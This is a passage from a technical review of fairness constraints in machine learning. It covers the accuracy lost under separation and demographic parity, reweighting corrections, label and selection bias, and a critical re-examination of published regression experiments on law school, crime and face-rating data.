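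For yes-or-no outcomes, Woodworth and colleagues find that the amount of data needed depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome. They describe a two-step method that first trains a classifier under an approximate equalized odds constraint, then adjusts its outputs on fresh data. Their upper limit on the method's extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the rarest combination, so halving it takes four times as many people in that combination. A population formula leaves out this extra error, which can be substantial when one group is small.

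### A lower bound for other kinds of data

Part of the result holds without the Gaussian assumption. If f satisfies separation, then f and A are independent among people with the same outcome, so any covariance between them comes only from how their averages change with the outcome. If the average of A is a linear function of Y, this covariance is r Cov(f, Y), the same constraint as before.

This step holds whether or not f is linear, and also for predictors that involve some randomness. If P is now the best possible predictor of any form, the rest of the derivation is unchanged. No predictor that satisfies separation can then have an R-squared above R²(sep), so the formula gives a lower bound on the accuracy lost. In the Gaussian case a linear predictor reaches the bound, so the best predictor that satisfies separation is linear.

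The average of A is always linear in a yes-or-no outcome, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The bound therefore applies to every model that predicts the probability of such an outcome, if we measure its accuracy by squared error. For a numerical outcome and two groups, the average of A is the share of people at each outcome who belong to group 1. When grades follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, this share traces an S-shaped curve, so the formula is only an approximation. To get an exact bound, an analyst can replace rP in the derivation with the best prediction of that share from X and A, which requires fitting an extra model.

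The bound uses the R² of the best possible predictor, and in practice nobody knows that value exactly. A fitted model's R² is usually lower. Since the minimum accuracy loss falls as R² rises, using the fitted model's R² tends to overstate that minimum.

The bound can also be far below the true cost. In the earlier example of 100 people, the only feature is a high or low test score, which has true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in group one and 60% and 10% in group two. The correlation between group and outcome gives an r² of 0.06, and a model that uses group and score has an R² of 0.37. According to the bound, a predictor that satisfies separation can have an R² of at most 0.34, a loss of at least about 0.03.

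The best such predictor has an R² of only 0.23. To satisfy separation, the institution must randomly treat 22% of the high scorers in group one as low scorers, and 6% of the low scorers in group two as high scorers. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 15.6%. The predictor assigns a 73% chance of a positive outcome to everyone treated as a high scorer and a 23% chance to everyone else.

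No other rule does better, because the rule above is at the limit in both groups. In group one, the true positive rate cannot exceed four times the false positive rate. In group two, the false negative rate must be at least four ninths of the true negative rate.

The actual loss of accuracy in this example is 0.14, about five times the lower bound. The bound accounts for the correlation between group and outcome, but separation also requires removing the difference in how the test errs in each group. Correcting two datasets with the same r and R² can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

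### When no useful predictor satisfies separation

In the test example, a predictor that satisfies separation must either randomise or make the same prediction for everyone. A deterministic rule gives the same prediction to everyone in the same group with the same score. If it made two different predictions in group one, 80% of the people there with a positive outcome would get one prediction and 20% would get the other, and no division of group two by test score produces those proportions.

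Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, show that numerical outcomes can present the same problem. They study a linear model in which A influences a measured feature X and an unmeasured feature H, and both of these influence the outcome:

X = qA + E₁, H = bA + E₂, Y = cX + dH + E₃

Here q, b, c and d are constants, and A and the three noise terms are independent. Tang and Zhang assume that c is not zero, that A and Y are related, and that the noise terms have smooth densities that are positive everywhere. They prove that if at most one of E₁ and the combined noise E₃ + dE₂ is Gaussian, no linear predictor that gives X any weight can satisfy separation. A predictor that uses A alone also fails, so the only linear predictors that satisfy separation are constant.

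An analyst could still fit a linear model to such data, impose the covariance constraint and use the formula to calculate a modest loss of accuracy. But that would be the loss from removing only one correlation. Among people with the same outcome, the predictions would still depend on group in ways that the correlation does not measure.

The theorem does not rule out separation when both noise terms are Gaussian, even if the attribute is not. In the earlier example, the two groups have average grades of 3.2 and 2.8, and the best model accounts for half of the variation within each group. If the groups are equal in size and grades have a variance of 0.12 within each, the overall variance is 0.16, so r² is 0.25 and R² is 0.625. If the features and grades are also jointly Gaussian within each group, with the same covariances in both, a linear predictor can satisfy separation exactly. The best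 linear predictor that does so has an R² of 0.57, which raises the MSE from 0.060 to 0.069.

Tang and Zhang also state a general condition for deterministic predictors. For each outcome y and each possible prediction, take the people with outcome y whose features lead to that prediction. They must make up the same share of every group's members with outcome y. More precisely, the integral

Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) p(x | a, y) dx

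must have the same value for every group a. Here p(x | a, y) is the density of the features within a group at a given outcome, and the delta function δ picks out the features that lead to the prediction ŷ. A predictor that ignores A meets the condition if X is independent of A given Y. Otherwise the predictor has to fit the distribution of features in each group very closely, and training for accuracy gives it no reason to do so.

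Randomised predictors are less restricted. Tang and Zhang prove that if A, X and Y are continuous and X adds information about Y beyond A, then under mild conditions some randomised predictor satisfies separation without being independent of the features. The theorem does not establish how accurate that predictor is, so separation could still remove nearly all of the unconstrained R². With randomisation, two applicants with identical records may also receive different predictions, which Tang and Zhang warn can have harmful social effects.

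The loss of accuracy is simpler to find when X is independent of A given Y, the assumption in Xi and Yu's Proposition 1. Xu proves that if every outcome can also occur in every group, the best predictor that satisfies separation does exactly as well as the best one that uses X alone. Xu states this for mutual information, but it also holds for MSE because the proof matches the whole joint distribution of prediction and outcome. In large samples, reweighting here amounts to deleting A, so it satisfies separation with the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

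An example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that other corrections can reduce accuracy by far more than the minimum, even under this assumption. In one version, A matches a yes-or-no outcome 95% of the time and a feature X matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate classifier follows A whenever the two disagree, so it effectively uses A alone and makes errors for 5% of people. A classifier that uses X alone satisfies equalized odds and makes errors for 10%. But suppose an analyst starts with the first classifier's decisions and adjusts them afterwards to satisfy equalized odds. Those decisions don't include the information in X, so the adjusted classifier can do no better than chance, with errors for 50% of people.

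The minimum loss in this example is therefore 5 percentage points, but adjusting the decisions after training lowers accuracy by 45. Reweighting would avoid the extra loss, because the classifier would have to use X.

### Demographic parity has an exact price

Researchers know much more about how demographic parity affects accuracy. Del Barrio and colleagues report a theorem by Le Gouic and Loubes that gives the exact minimum rise in MSE for predictors that can use A. The best unconstrained predictions can have a different distribution in each group, but parity requires one distribution for all groups. The minimum rise in MSE is the average squared distance that these predictions must move to reach the Wasserstein barycentre, the shared distribution that minimises this average. The theorem requires the unconstrained predictions to have a density in each group, but they need not be Gaussian.

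If there are two groups, with shares π and 1 − π, and the predictions in each follow a bell curve, the minimum rise in MSE is

π(1 − π) [(gap in average predictions)² + (gap in standard deviations)²]

In the grades example, the groups are the same size, their average predictions differ by 0.4, and the spreads are the same. Parity therefore raises the MSE by 0.04, from 0.060 to 0.100, which agrees with the R² − r² formula. Separation raised it by less than 0.01.

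Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, notes that Chzhen and colleagues derived the barycentre result at about the same time as Le Gouic and colleagues. Zhao's own bounds cover predictors that cannot use A. Under parity, the MSEs of two groups must add up to at least half the squared gap between their average outcomes. For the grades, this minimum is 0.08, or an average of 0.04 per group, even if the features would otherwise allow perfect predictions. Zhao also gives examples that reach the bound, so it cannot be tightened in general. An analyst can calculate the bound from the outcomes alone.

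Zhao warns that the overall error can hide a large loss for a small group. The same is true of separation, because a small group contributes little to the correlation r. Suppose the students averaging 2.8 made up only 6% of the total instead of half. Under the formula, overall MSE would rise by about 0.002 instead of 0.009, which looks negligible. But the small group's MSE would rise from 0.060 to 0.093, while everyone else's would barely change. The model would overpredict the small group's grades by 0.18 on average. That might help these students gain admission, but it would be a problem if the school also used the predictions to decide who needs academic support.

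*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) examines how closely an algorithm with limited data can approach the best predictor under demographic parity. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires parity only at chosen points of the distribution, such as an admission cut-off. It derives the best predictor that takes a limited number of values, and shows that the accuracy lost by limiting the values approaches zero as their number grows.

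*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) contains the recent regression result closest to separation. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same underlying ability, and derives the best predictor exactly. This predictor ranks each person against members of the same group with the same ability, then averages the predictions that people at that rank receive across all the groups.

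This works because Generali Lince and colleagues assume that the model can calculate ability from a student's features and group. Separation compares people with the same true outcome, which is not available when the model makes a prediction. The model therefore cannot determine which students to rank against one another, so the transport argument does not apply. For numerical outcomes, an exact formula for the accuracy lost to separation appears to be available only in special cases, such as Gaussian data or features that are independent of group given the outcome.

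## Simulations where the truth is known

Simulations can test how accurate a corrected model is when no formula applies. Researchers choose the process that generates the data, so they know the true densities, outcomes and differences between groups. They can tell whether a loss of accuracy comes from the correction itself, from errors in estimating the weights or from faulty records.

### FairReweighing on simulated jump heights

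Xi and Yu tested FairReweighing on 5,000 simulated people, using linear regression to predict how high each person can jump. The model uses their gender, age and height but not their muscular power, which also affects the jump. About 70% of the people are men, who average 1.75 metres in height and 0.6 in power, compared with 1.65 metres and 0.5 for women.

Because Xi and Yu wrote the simulation, they could calculate the weights from the true densities as well as from estimates. The table shows the results with gender as the sensitive attribute:

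| Weights | R² | Density ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 1.580 | 0.157 |
| True densities | 0.566 | 1.027 | 0.008 |
| Radius-neighbours estimate | 0.577 | 1.075 | 0.017 |
| Kernel estimate | 0.555 | 1.064 | 0.016 |

FairReweighing removed about nine tenths of the measured violation and lowered R² by 0.017 to 0.039. Using estimated densities left about twice as much mutual information as using the true ones, although the two had a correlation of 0.99. Perfect estimates would therefore remove only about half of the remaining violation.

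The accuracy figures are less reliable. The kernel version has the lowest R², 0.555, which should correspond to an MSE of about 0.021, but its MSE is listed as 0.019, the same as the uncorrected model's. The differences between the three weighted models may therefore mean little.

The Gaussian formula comes close to predicting the loss. If we ignore age and treat the jump as the sum of height and power, gender accounts for 18% of the variance and the unconstrained model has an R² of 0.59, almost exactly what Xi and Yu report. The formula then gives an R² of 0.55 under separation, a loss of 0.04. The reported losses are smaller, perhaps because the correction was incomplete. Extreme weights may also have contributed. Women's jumps vary much less than men's, so a woman with an exceptional jump gets an enormous weight. In this simplified version, the average squared weight for women is infinite,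 so the model may be unstable even if the weights are computed from the true densities.

The simulated data also suit FairReweighing. Gender shifts height and power by the same amount, and within each gender the two vary equally. Men and women with the same jump therefore have the same average height, so the independence assumption behind Proposition 1 holds on average. It does not hold exactly, because at any given jump men's heights are about 1.5 times as spread out as women's. Deleting gender from the features would also give an R² of 0.55. A harder test would let gender affect height and power by different amounts.

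### Accuracy barely moves while missed cases shift

Ionescu and colleagues varied their data more systematically, simulating six conditions 3,000 times each, with 10,000 people in every dataset. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population. The predicted event, such as an illness, affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. The researchers trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested each one on 3,000 people who were not in its training data.

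Reweighting changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier in every condition. But it made the models miss more cases in whichever group had the higher prevalence. When the minority had the higher prevalence, the logistic regression's false negative rate in that group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Across the six classifiers, the rise ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

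The effect depended on the group's size, as the results for logistic regression show:

| Higher-prevalence group's share of population | Its prevalence (other group's) | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% (10%) | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% (10%) | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 50% | 10% (7%) | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
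| 80% | 10% (7%) | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

The shift in log-odds explains this pattern because it is larger for smaller groups. An analyst can calculate the shift from group sizes and prevalence alone, before training a model. A shift of −0.26 multiplies the odds by 0.77. The unweighted model flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%, but the reweighted model flags members of the minority only if their risk is at least about 57%.

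The shift predicts which group's predictions will get worse, but not exactly how many cases the model will miss. The two middle rows have similar shifts, but the false negative rate rises by 3.6 points in one and 5.3 in the other. The number of missed cases also depends on how many people with the event are close to the threshold, which an analyst can learn only from a fitted model.

Overall accuracy barely reflects the change because the model misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms. In the 20% minority, the share of people whom the model flagged fell from 12.6% to 11.1%, or 154 fewer per 10,000. Of those 154, 82 had the event and 72 did not, so the model made 10 more errors per 10,000 members of the minority, or 2 per 10,000 people in the whole population. People with a risk between 50% and 57% are only slightly more likely to have the event than not, so reclassifying them hardly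 affects accuracy, although a missed illness may matter far more than a false alarm.

The small change in accuracy is also partly due to the choice of data. Group membership accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation in the outcome, so there was little for a correction to remove. A correction could reduce accuracy much more when prevalence differs greatly between groups.

Reweighting did not always reduce the disparity either. When the higher-prevalence group was a minority, the decision tree's false negative rates differed between groups by only 0.3 points without reweighting, but by 4.3 points in the opposite direction with it. The same weights can therefore reduce the disparity for one type of model and increase it for another on the same data.

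### Demographic parity or equalized odds?

When the higher-prevalence group was a minority, the results fit equalized odds better than Ionescu and colleagues' demographic parity interpretation, as they did when the lower-prevalence group was a minority. The gap in positive predictions fell by about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points, while the gap in false negative rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Their other figures imply that the gap in false positive rates also shrank, from about 0.9 points to 0.2 points in the opposite direction.

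The remaining gap in positive predictions is the size that equalized odds would produce. The prevalences differ by 3.5 points, and after reweighting, the minority's true and false positive rates are about 63% and 3%. By the formula given earlier, the expected gap is 3.5 × 0.60, or 2.1 points.

The weights did not produce demographic parity because they shifted the log-odds too little. In the simulation, belonging to the minority, which has the higher prevalence, adds 0.7 to a person's log-odds. The other features are unrelated to group, so parity would require removing all of that 0.7. The weights lower the minority's log-odds by 0.26 and raise the majority's by 0.08, which removes only 0.34.

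Reweighting may not come close to equalized odds on other data. In the earlier example of 100 people, it left the gaps in error rates unchanged. Many clinical models also leave out race, as Ionescu and colleagues point out, so other features correlated with race carry the group differences. The simple log-odds shift would not apply to such a model.

Their practical warning applies whichever criterion the weights are meant to satisfy. About three quarters of the reduction in the false negative gap came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from finding more in the majority. A hospital that wants to find more cases in one group without missing more in another should not expect reweighting to do this.

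### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Ionescu and colleagues assumed accurate records, but they use postpartum depression as an example of how inaccurate records could change the conclusion. If a minority group truly has a higher prevalence and its records are accurate, reweighting makes a model miss more of the group's cases. But if its members are less likely to be screened, the group may appear to have a lower prevalence than it does. Reweighting would then raise the group's predicted risk and could make the predictions more accurate.

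Testing this idea requires both the true outcomes and the biased ones. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated some datasets with true outcomes that were unrelated to group. They also took the COMPAS data on reoffending, treated the recorded outcomes as the truth and corrupted some of them in a way that depended on group. They trained classifiers on the corrupted outcomes and tested them against both the corrupted and the uncorrupted outcomes.

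Three of Wick and colleagues' classifiers included a fairness correction. One used Kamiran and Calders's weights, another added a penalty for unequal rates of positive prediction, and the third applied the same penalty to extra data without outcomes. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' rates of positive prediction, which is a measure of demographic parity, not separation. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which reflects both missed positives and false alarms.

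When Wick and colleagues tested the fairer classifiers against the corrupted outcomes, the classifiers sometimes looked less accurate, which is the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But they were more accurate than the uncorrected classifier when tested against the true outcomes, and this advantage grew with the share of corrupted outcomes.

A small example shows how the same correction can both raise and lower measured accuracy. Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans, and half of each group has a strong credit record. In both groups, 80% of applicants with a strong record and 20% of those with a weak one would repay. But the data wrongly list as defaulters half of the applicants in group two who would repay. Group two's repayment rate therefore appears to be 40% for applicants with a strong record and 10% for those with a weak one.

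A model that fits these data perfectly would reject everyone in group two at a threshold of 50%. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, the prediction for strong applicants in group two rises to 55%, so the model accepts them. It now makes the right decision for 80% of group two instead of 50%. Measured against the faulty records, however, its accuracy in that group falls from 75% to 65%. The MSE of the predicted probabilities across both groups shows the same reversal:

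| Outcomes used for testing | MSE without weights | MSE with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| True | 0.203 | 0.180 |

An analyst with only the recorded outcomes would report that the correction raised the MSE by 0.010, when it actually lowered the MSE by 0.023.

Measures of separation have the same problem. In both groups, the corrected model accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so its decisions satisfy equalized odds. But measured against the records, its false positive rate is 20% in group one and 40% in group two.

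### Which biases reverse the cost

*Recovering from Biased Data* covers data in which some of a disadvantaged group's positives are missing, as well as the mislabelled positives described earlier. The table shows which corrections recover the most accurate classifier, assuming unlimited data, equal true base rates and equally predictable outcomes in both groups:

| Correction | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
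|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

The reweighting in this analysis matches the disadvantaged group's base rate to the other group's, whereas Kamiran and Calders's weights match it to the overall rate.

Requiring only equal true positive rates, a criterion known as equal opportunity, works in all three cases because both faults affect a group's positives at random. A random sample of the positives has the same true positive rate as the full set, so the best classifier still meets the requirement on the biased data. But it must also have the lowest error there. This is true when

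(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and η is the error rate of the best classifier on the true outcomes. The biased data include a share β₊ of that group's positives and β₋ of its negatives, with a share ν of the included positives mislabeled. If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone has a lower error on the biased data than the best classifier does, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does. In the loan example the two expressions equal 0.2 and 0.7, so enforcing equal true positive rates would recover the best classifier.

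*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also shows that they remain sufficient when some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', as long as no one's error rate exceeds η. The proof works because these biases do not change the order in which an accurate model ranks people within a group, so a correction only has to move each group's threshold to the right place. *Recovering from Biased Data* dismisses demographic parity as a correction, but Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which it also recovers the best classifier.

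Reweighting can fail when both faults occur, because their effects on the group's recorded base rate may cancel out. Suppose a group has 300 positives and 900 negatives, and the other group also has a base rate of 25%. If two thirds of the first group's negatives are missing and half of its positives are mislabelled, the data show 150 positives and 450 negatives. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so every weight equals 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Half of the people who should be accepted are still labelled negative, and with slightly more mislabelling a model would reject the whole group.

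Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, reach a less favourable conclusion about reweighting and mislabelled outcomes. They show that Kamiran and Calders's weights reverse a particular kind of selection bias, in which a person's chance of appearing in the data depends only on their group and outcome, but do not reverse label bias. This need not contradict the table, which only concerns whether each decision falls on the correct side of the threshold, because Favier and colleagues ask whether the predicted probabilities are right.

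In the loan example, when half of group two's positives are mislabelled, reweighting gives strong applicants a predicted chance of 71% in group one and equally strong applicants 55% in group two, though the model accepts both. If instead the labels are correct but two thirds of group two's positives are missing, the recorded base rate in group two is again 25%, but reweighting predicts 73% for strong applicants in both groups. This is below the true figure of 80% because the missing positives also lower the overall base rate, which the weights preserve.

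Experiments on selection bias have been less encouraging than this theory. Favier and colleagues simulated it and found that reweighting performed worse than they expected. They suggest that the random forest they used may respond less to weights than other models do. Wick and colleagues combined selection bias with a constant 20% rate of label bias. They found that reweighting and the penalty on training data both overcorrected, producing classifiers that were unfair to the previously favoured group and became less accurate as selection bias increased. Only the classifier that used extra data without outcomes avoided this, because those data had no selection bias.

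All these favourable results assume that the groups' true base rates are equal. Wick and colleagues also tested their classifiers on COMPAS data in which the rates of reoffending differed. With little label bias, the fairness corrections reduced accuracy even when it was measured against the true outcomes, but as label bias increased, they eventually improved it. A correction therefore improves accuracy only when the gain from undoing the bias exceeds the loss from removing real differences.

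Label bias can also hide a real difference. Suppose an illness affects 13.5% of one group and 10% of another, but doctors record only 74% of the cases in the first group. Both groups then have a recorded prevalence of 10%, so reweighting leaves the data unchanged and the model still underestimates risk in the first group.

### Correcting the outcomes as well as the weights

Other pre-processing methods estimate what the data would look like if group membership had no effect. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) tested two of them on simulated credit applications. Both methods use a causal diagram. For every variable that the sensitive attribute affects, including the outcome, they replace each value in one group with the value at the same rank in the other.

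Leininger and colleagues first trained models on the original data with an increasingly strong penalty for unequal predictions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. As the penalty increased, AUC fell on the original test data but rose on test data from a simulated world in which group had no effect, and on data that the two methods had adjusted.

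Training ordinary models on the adjusted data cut the gap in false positive rates from about 22 percentage points to 3 or 4, while AUC went from 0.887 to 0.886 with one method and 0.893 with the other. On 83,808 real mortgage applications from Wisconsin, AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.712 and 0.713 with the two methods.

These figures do not measure accuracy cost as defined earlier, because the models were tested on different outcomes. The methods also remove group differences from the test data, so a model that predicts no such differences will do better on that data. In the simulation, Leininger and colleagues could compare the adjusted data with the world that data was meant to reproduce. They could not do this for the mortgages, because nobody knows what the decisions would have been if race had no effect. They also treat every effect of the sensitive attribute as unjust and assume that the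 causal diagram is correct.

Real data can sometimes rule out label bias as the cause of a gap between groups. Favier and colleagues again assume equal true base rates, and consider mislabelling that depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Such mislabelling makes some recorded outcomes uncertain even for people whose true outcomes are certain. It therefore cannot have caused a gap in recorded base rates if both groups include some people who are certain to have a positive record and others who are certain to have a negative one. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that this test is too strict for practical use, since it requires knowing each person's exact probability of a positive record.

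No such test exists for selection bias. Favier and colleagues prove that if the true base rates are equal, some pattern of missing people can always explain the recorded data. An analyst who believes two groups have the same true base rate can therefore attribute any recorded gap between them to selection, and the data alone cannot disprove it.

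## Regression experiments on real data

With real data, the true densities are unknown and the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Researchers can still train a model with and without a correction and compare the two on held-out cases. Few regression studies do this for separation and report both the accuracy and the remaining violation. Xi and Yu ran the most direct tests, applying FairReweighing to law school grades, crime rates and ratings of faces.

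### Law school grades and crime rates

Xi and Yu randomly divided each dataset in half, trained a linear regression on one half and tested it on the other. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. They chose the kernel width by cross-validation on the violation of separation, so they did not tune the weights for accuracy.

The crime data cover 1,994 communities in the United States. They combine the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995 (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Communities and Crime*, 2009). The outcome is the violent crime rate, rescaled from 0 to 1. Xi and Yu point out that a city might use predictions of this rate to decide how many police officers each community needs. If the predictions violated separation, communities with the same crime rate but different racial make-ups would tend to receive different levels of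 policing.

Xi and Yu tested three versions of the sensitive attribute on these data: whether a community is mainly white, its percentage of Black residents, and its percentages of Black, white and Asian residents together. The table shows R² before and after reweighting, with the relative changes in R² and MSE:

| Data and attribute | Density estimate | R² before | R² after | Change in R² | Change in MSE |
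|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | Neighbours | 0.526 | 0.543 | +3% | +1% |
| Law school, race | Kernel | 0.526 | 0.516 | −2% | +8% |
| Crime, mainly white or not | Neighbours | 0.626 | 0.562 | −10% | +20% |
| Crime, mainly white or not | Kernel | 0.626 | 0.567 | −9% | +15% |
| Crime, percentage Black | Neighbours | 0.632 | 0.532 | −16% | +20% |
| Crime, percentage Black | Kernel | 0.632 | 0.538 | −15% | +25% |
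| Crime, three percentages | Neighbours | 0.635 | 0.529 | −17% | +25% |
| Crime, three percentages | Kernel | 0.635 | 0.493 | −22% | +35% |

The changes in MSE are approximate because Xi and Yu report only three decimals, so an MSE of 0.020 could be anything from 0.0195 to 0.0205.

Xi and Yu describe the accuracy after reweighting as comparable to that of the uncorrected model, which is fair for the law school data but generous for the crime data. They put the loss of accuracy at approximately 15% for the three percentages together, but R² fell by 17% or 22% and MSE rose by 25% or 35%. Their figure best fits the square root of the MSE, which rose by 12% or 16%.

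The results are reported without standard errors. The uncorrected crime model has an R² of 0.626, 0.632 and 0.635 in the three tests, which gives some idea of the noise, though the way race enters the model may explain part of that variation. Reweighting lowered R² by 0.06 to 0.14, much more than this variation, so it clearly reduced accuracy on the crime data. The changes on the law school data are too small to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

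Violations of separation fell sharply. Mutual information dropped from 0.056 to 0.014 or 0.017 on the law school data, and from 0.191 to 0.022 or 0.023 on the crime data with the yes-or-no attribute. For the percentage of Black residents, Xi and Yu's version of the measure for numeric attributes fell from 0.205 to 0.011 or 0.013.

Correcting for three percentages at once was harder. With the neighbours method, the violation for the percentage of Black residents fell only to 0.051, although R² was about as low as when Xi and Yu corrected for that percentage alone. The kernel method reduced the violations for Black and white residents to 0.022 each, but it lost the most accuracy of any correction in the table. One likely reason is that the density estimates have to cover four variables with fewer than 1,000 communities. The violation for Asian residents was 0.002 before and after the correction,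 so there was little to correct.

### Comparison with other methods

Xi and Yu also tested three existing methods. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) penalises a model for giving different predictions to members of different groups who have similar outcomes. The other two aim at demographic parity and at pairwise fairness, which concerns how often a model ranks pairs of people correctly.

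| Method | Law school MSE | Law school mutual information | Crime R² | Crime mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.626 | 0.191 |
| Berk and colleagues' penalty | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.553 | 0.043 |
| Demographic parity | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.548 | 0.046 |
| Pairwise fairness | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.474 | 0.065 |
| FairReweighing (neighbours) | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.562 | 0.022 |
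| FairReweighing (kernel) | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.567 | 0.023 |

On the crime data, both versions of FairReweighing reduced the separation violation more than any other method and kept more accuracy. On the law school data, they again reduced it the most, but the kernel version had the highest MSE.

The comparison favours FairReweighing. Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the other methods was designed specifically for separation. They also give only one result for each of those methods, although an analyst can usually adjust the strength of a penalty. A stronger penalty might have removed more of the violation, but the table does not show how much it would have reduced accuracy.

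The three other methods have identical MSE and R² for the percentage of Black residents and for the yes-or-no attribute. Xi and Yu apparently trained these models once, using the yes-or-no attribute, and then measured the violation for the percentage. Only FairReweighing used the percentage in training, so its much lower violation for that attribute is unsurprising.

Several methods for achieving separation in regression came before FairReweighing, which Xi and Yu call the first specifically designed to optimise for it. In 2020, *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* added a penalty for violations of separation to ordinary regression training, and Romano and colleagues' fair dummies also handle numerical outcomes. Berk and colleagues' penalty is close to separation too, because it compares people with similar outcomes. Steinberg and colleagues found that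 a linear model trained on the crime data predicted more crime in majority-Black communities than in others with the same recorded rate, so they used the group version of Berk's penalty to bring the predictions closer to separation. Comparing FairReweighing with methods like these would better test whether reweighting is an efficient way to achieve separation.

### Ratings of faces

Xi and Yu tested FairReweighing on a more complex model, a neural network trained to predict attractiveness ratings for 5,500 photographed faces. The sensitive attributes were the sex and race of the person in the photograph. One experiment used the average rating from 60 people, and another used the ratings of a single person, labelled P8.

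| Ratings | Weights | MSE | Correlation with ratings | Mutual information, sex | Mutual information, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 60 | None | 0.092 | 0.804 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Average of 60 | Neighbours | 0.101 | 0.796 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Average of 60 | Kernel | 0.097 | 0.801 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| P8 only | None | 0.188 | 0.563 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| P8 only | Neighbours | 0.173 | 0.594 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
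| P8 only | Kernel | 0.169 | 0.626 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

Reweighting raised the MSE by 10% or 5% for the average ratings but lowered it by 8% or 10% for P8's ratings. The correction can only make an optimal predictor less accurate, so the original network for P8 must have been some way from optimal. A single person's ratings are noisy, and a large network can easily overfit them. The weights may have happened to reduce this overfitting, or the difference may come from the randomness of training.

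Xi and Yu do not consider these results very informative, because the predictions were already close to separation. But the results do show that a small loss of accuracy on one set of outcomes can become a gain on another, even with the same photographs and the same type of network. The fairness results are also unstable at this scale. With P8's ratings, the neighbours method raised the mutual information for race from 0.003 to 0.012.

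### Checking the published figures

The MSE and R² figures for the law school data are inconsistent. They should imply the same outcome variance for every model, but the implied variance is 0.154 for the uncorrected model, 0.156 or 0.157 for the three other methods, and 0.162 and 0.163 for the two versions of FairReweighing. Rounding cannot explain the gap between FairReweighing and the uncorrected model. The two FairReweighing figures nearly agree, so they may come from a separate run on different test data, or Xi and Yu may have calculated R² differently for them.

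Reweighting looks worse by MSE than by R². MSE rose by 0.001 with the neighbours method and by 0.006 with the kernel method. Dividing these increases by a variance of 0.154 gives R² losses of about 0.006 and 0.039, but the R² column has a gain of 0.017 and a loss of 0.010. If the MSE figures are right, reweighting did not improve the predictions of law school grades, and the kernel method reduced accuracy by more than the R² figures indicate.

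Xi and Yu call the grades normalised, but the variance of 0.154, a standard deviation of 0.39, looks more like that of an ordinary 4-point scale. Standardised grades would have a standard deviation of 1, and grades on a scale from 0 to 1 would have to lie mostly near the two extremes to have one of 0.39. It is therefore unsafe to compare these MSEs directly with those from studies that rescale grades.

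The crime figures are more consistent. For the yes-or-no attribute, the implied variances agree within rounding and fit the standard deviation of 0.23 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository documentation, a variance of about 0.053. One small anomaly is that, for the percentage of Black residents, the neighbours method has both a lower MSE and a lower R² than the kernel method. Averaging over different random splits could produce this, because each test half had only 997 communities. That explanation is less likely for the similar mismatch in Xi and Yu's simulated data, where each test half had 2,500 people.

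The violation measure for numeric attributes also needs checking, because the baseline regression in Xi and Yu's printed equation uses the model's prediction instead of the true outcome. Readers can tell from the published results which version the code calculates. The errors of an ordinary linear regression are uncorrelated with its features, including the percentage of Black residents, so once the prediction is known, the true crime rate adds almost nothing to a linear estimate of that percentage. With the printed equation, the violation score would therefore rise from about zero for the uncorrected model to about 0.14, under the Gaussian formula's assumptions, for a model that fully satisfied separation.

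With the correct baseline, the expected score for an uncorrected linear model is

C = −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ² = r²(1 − R²) / [R²(1 − r²)]

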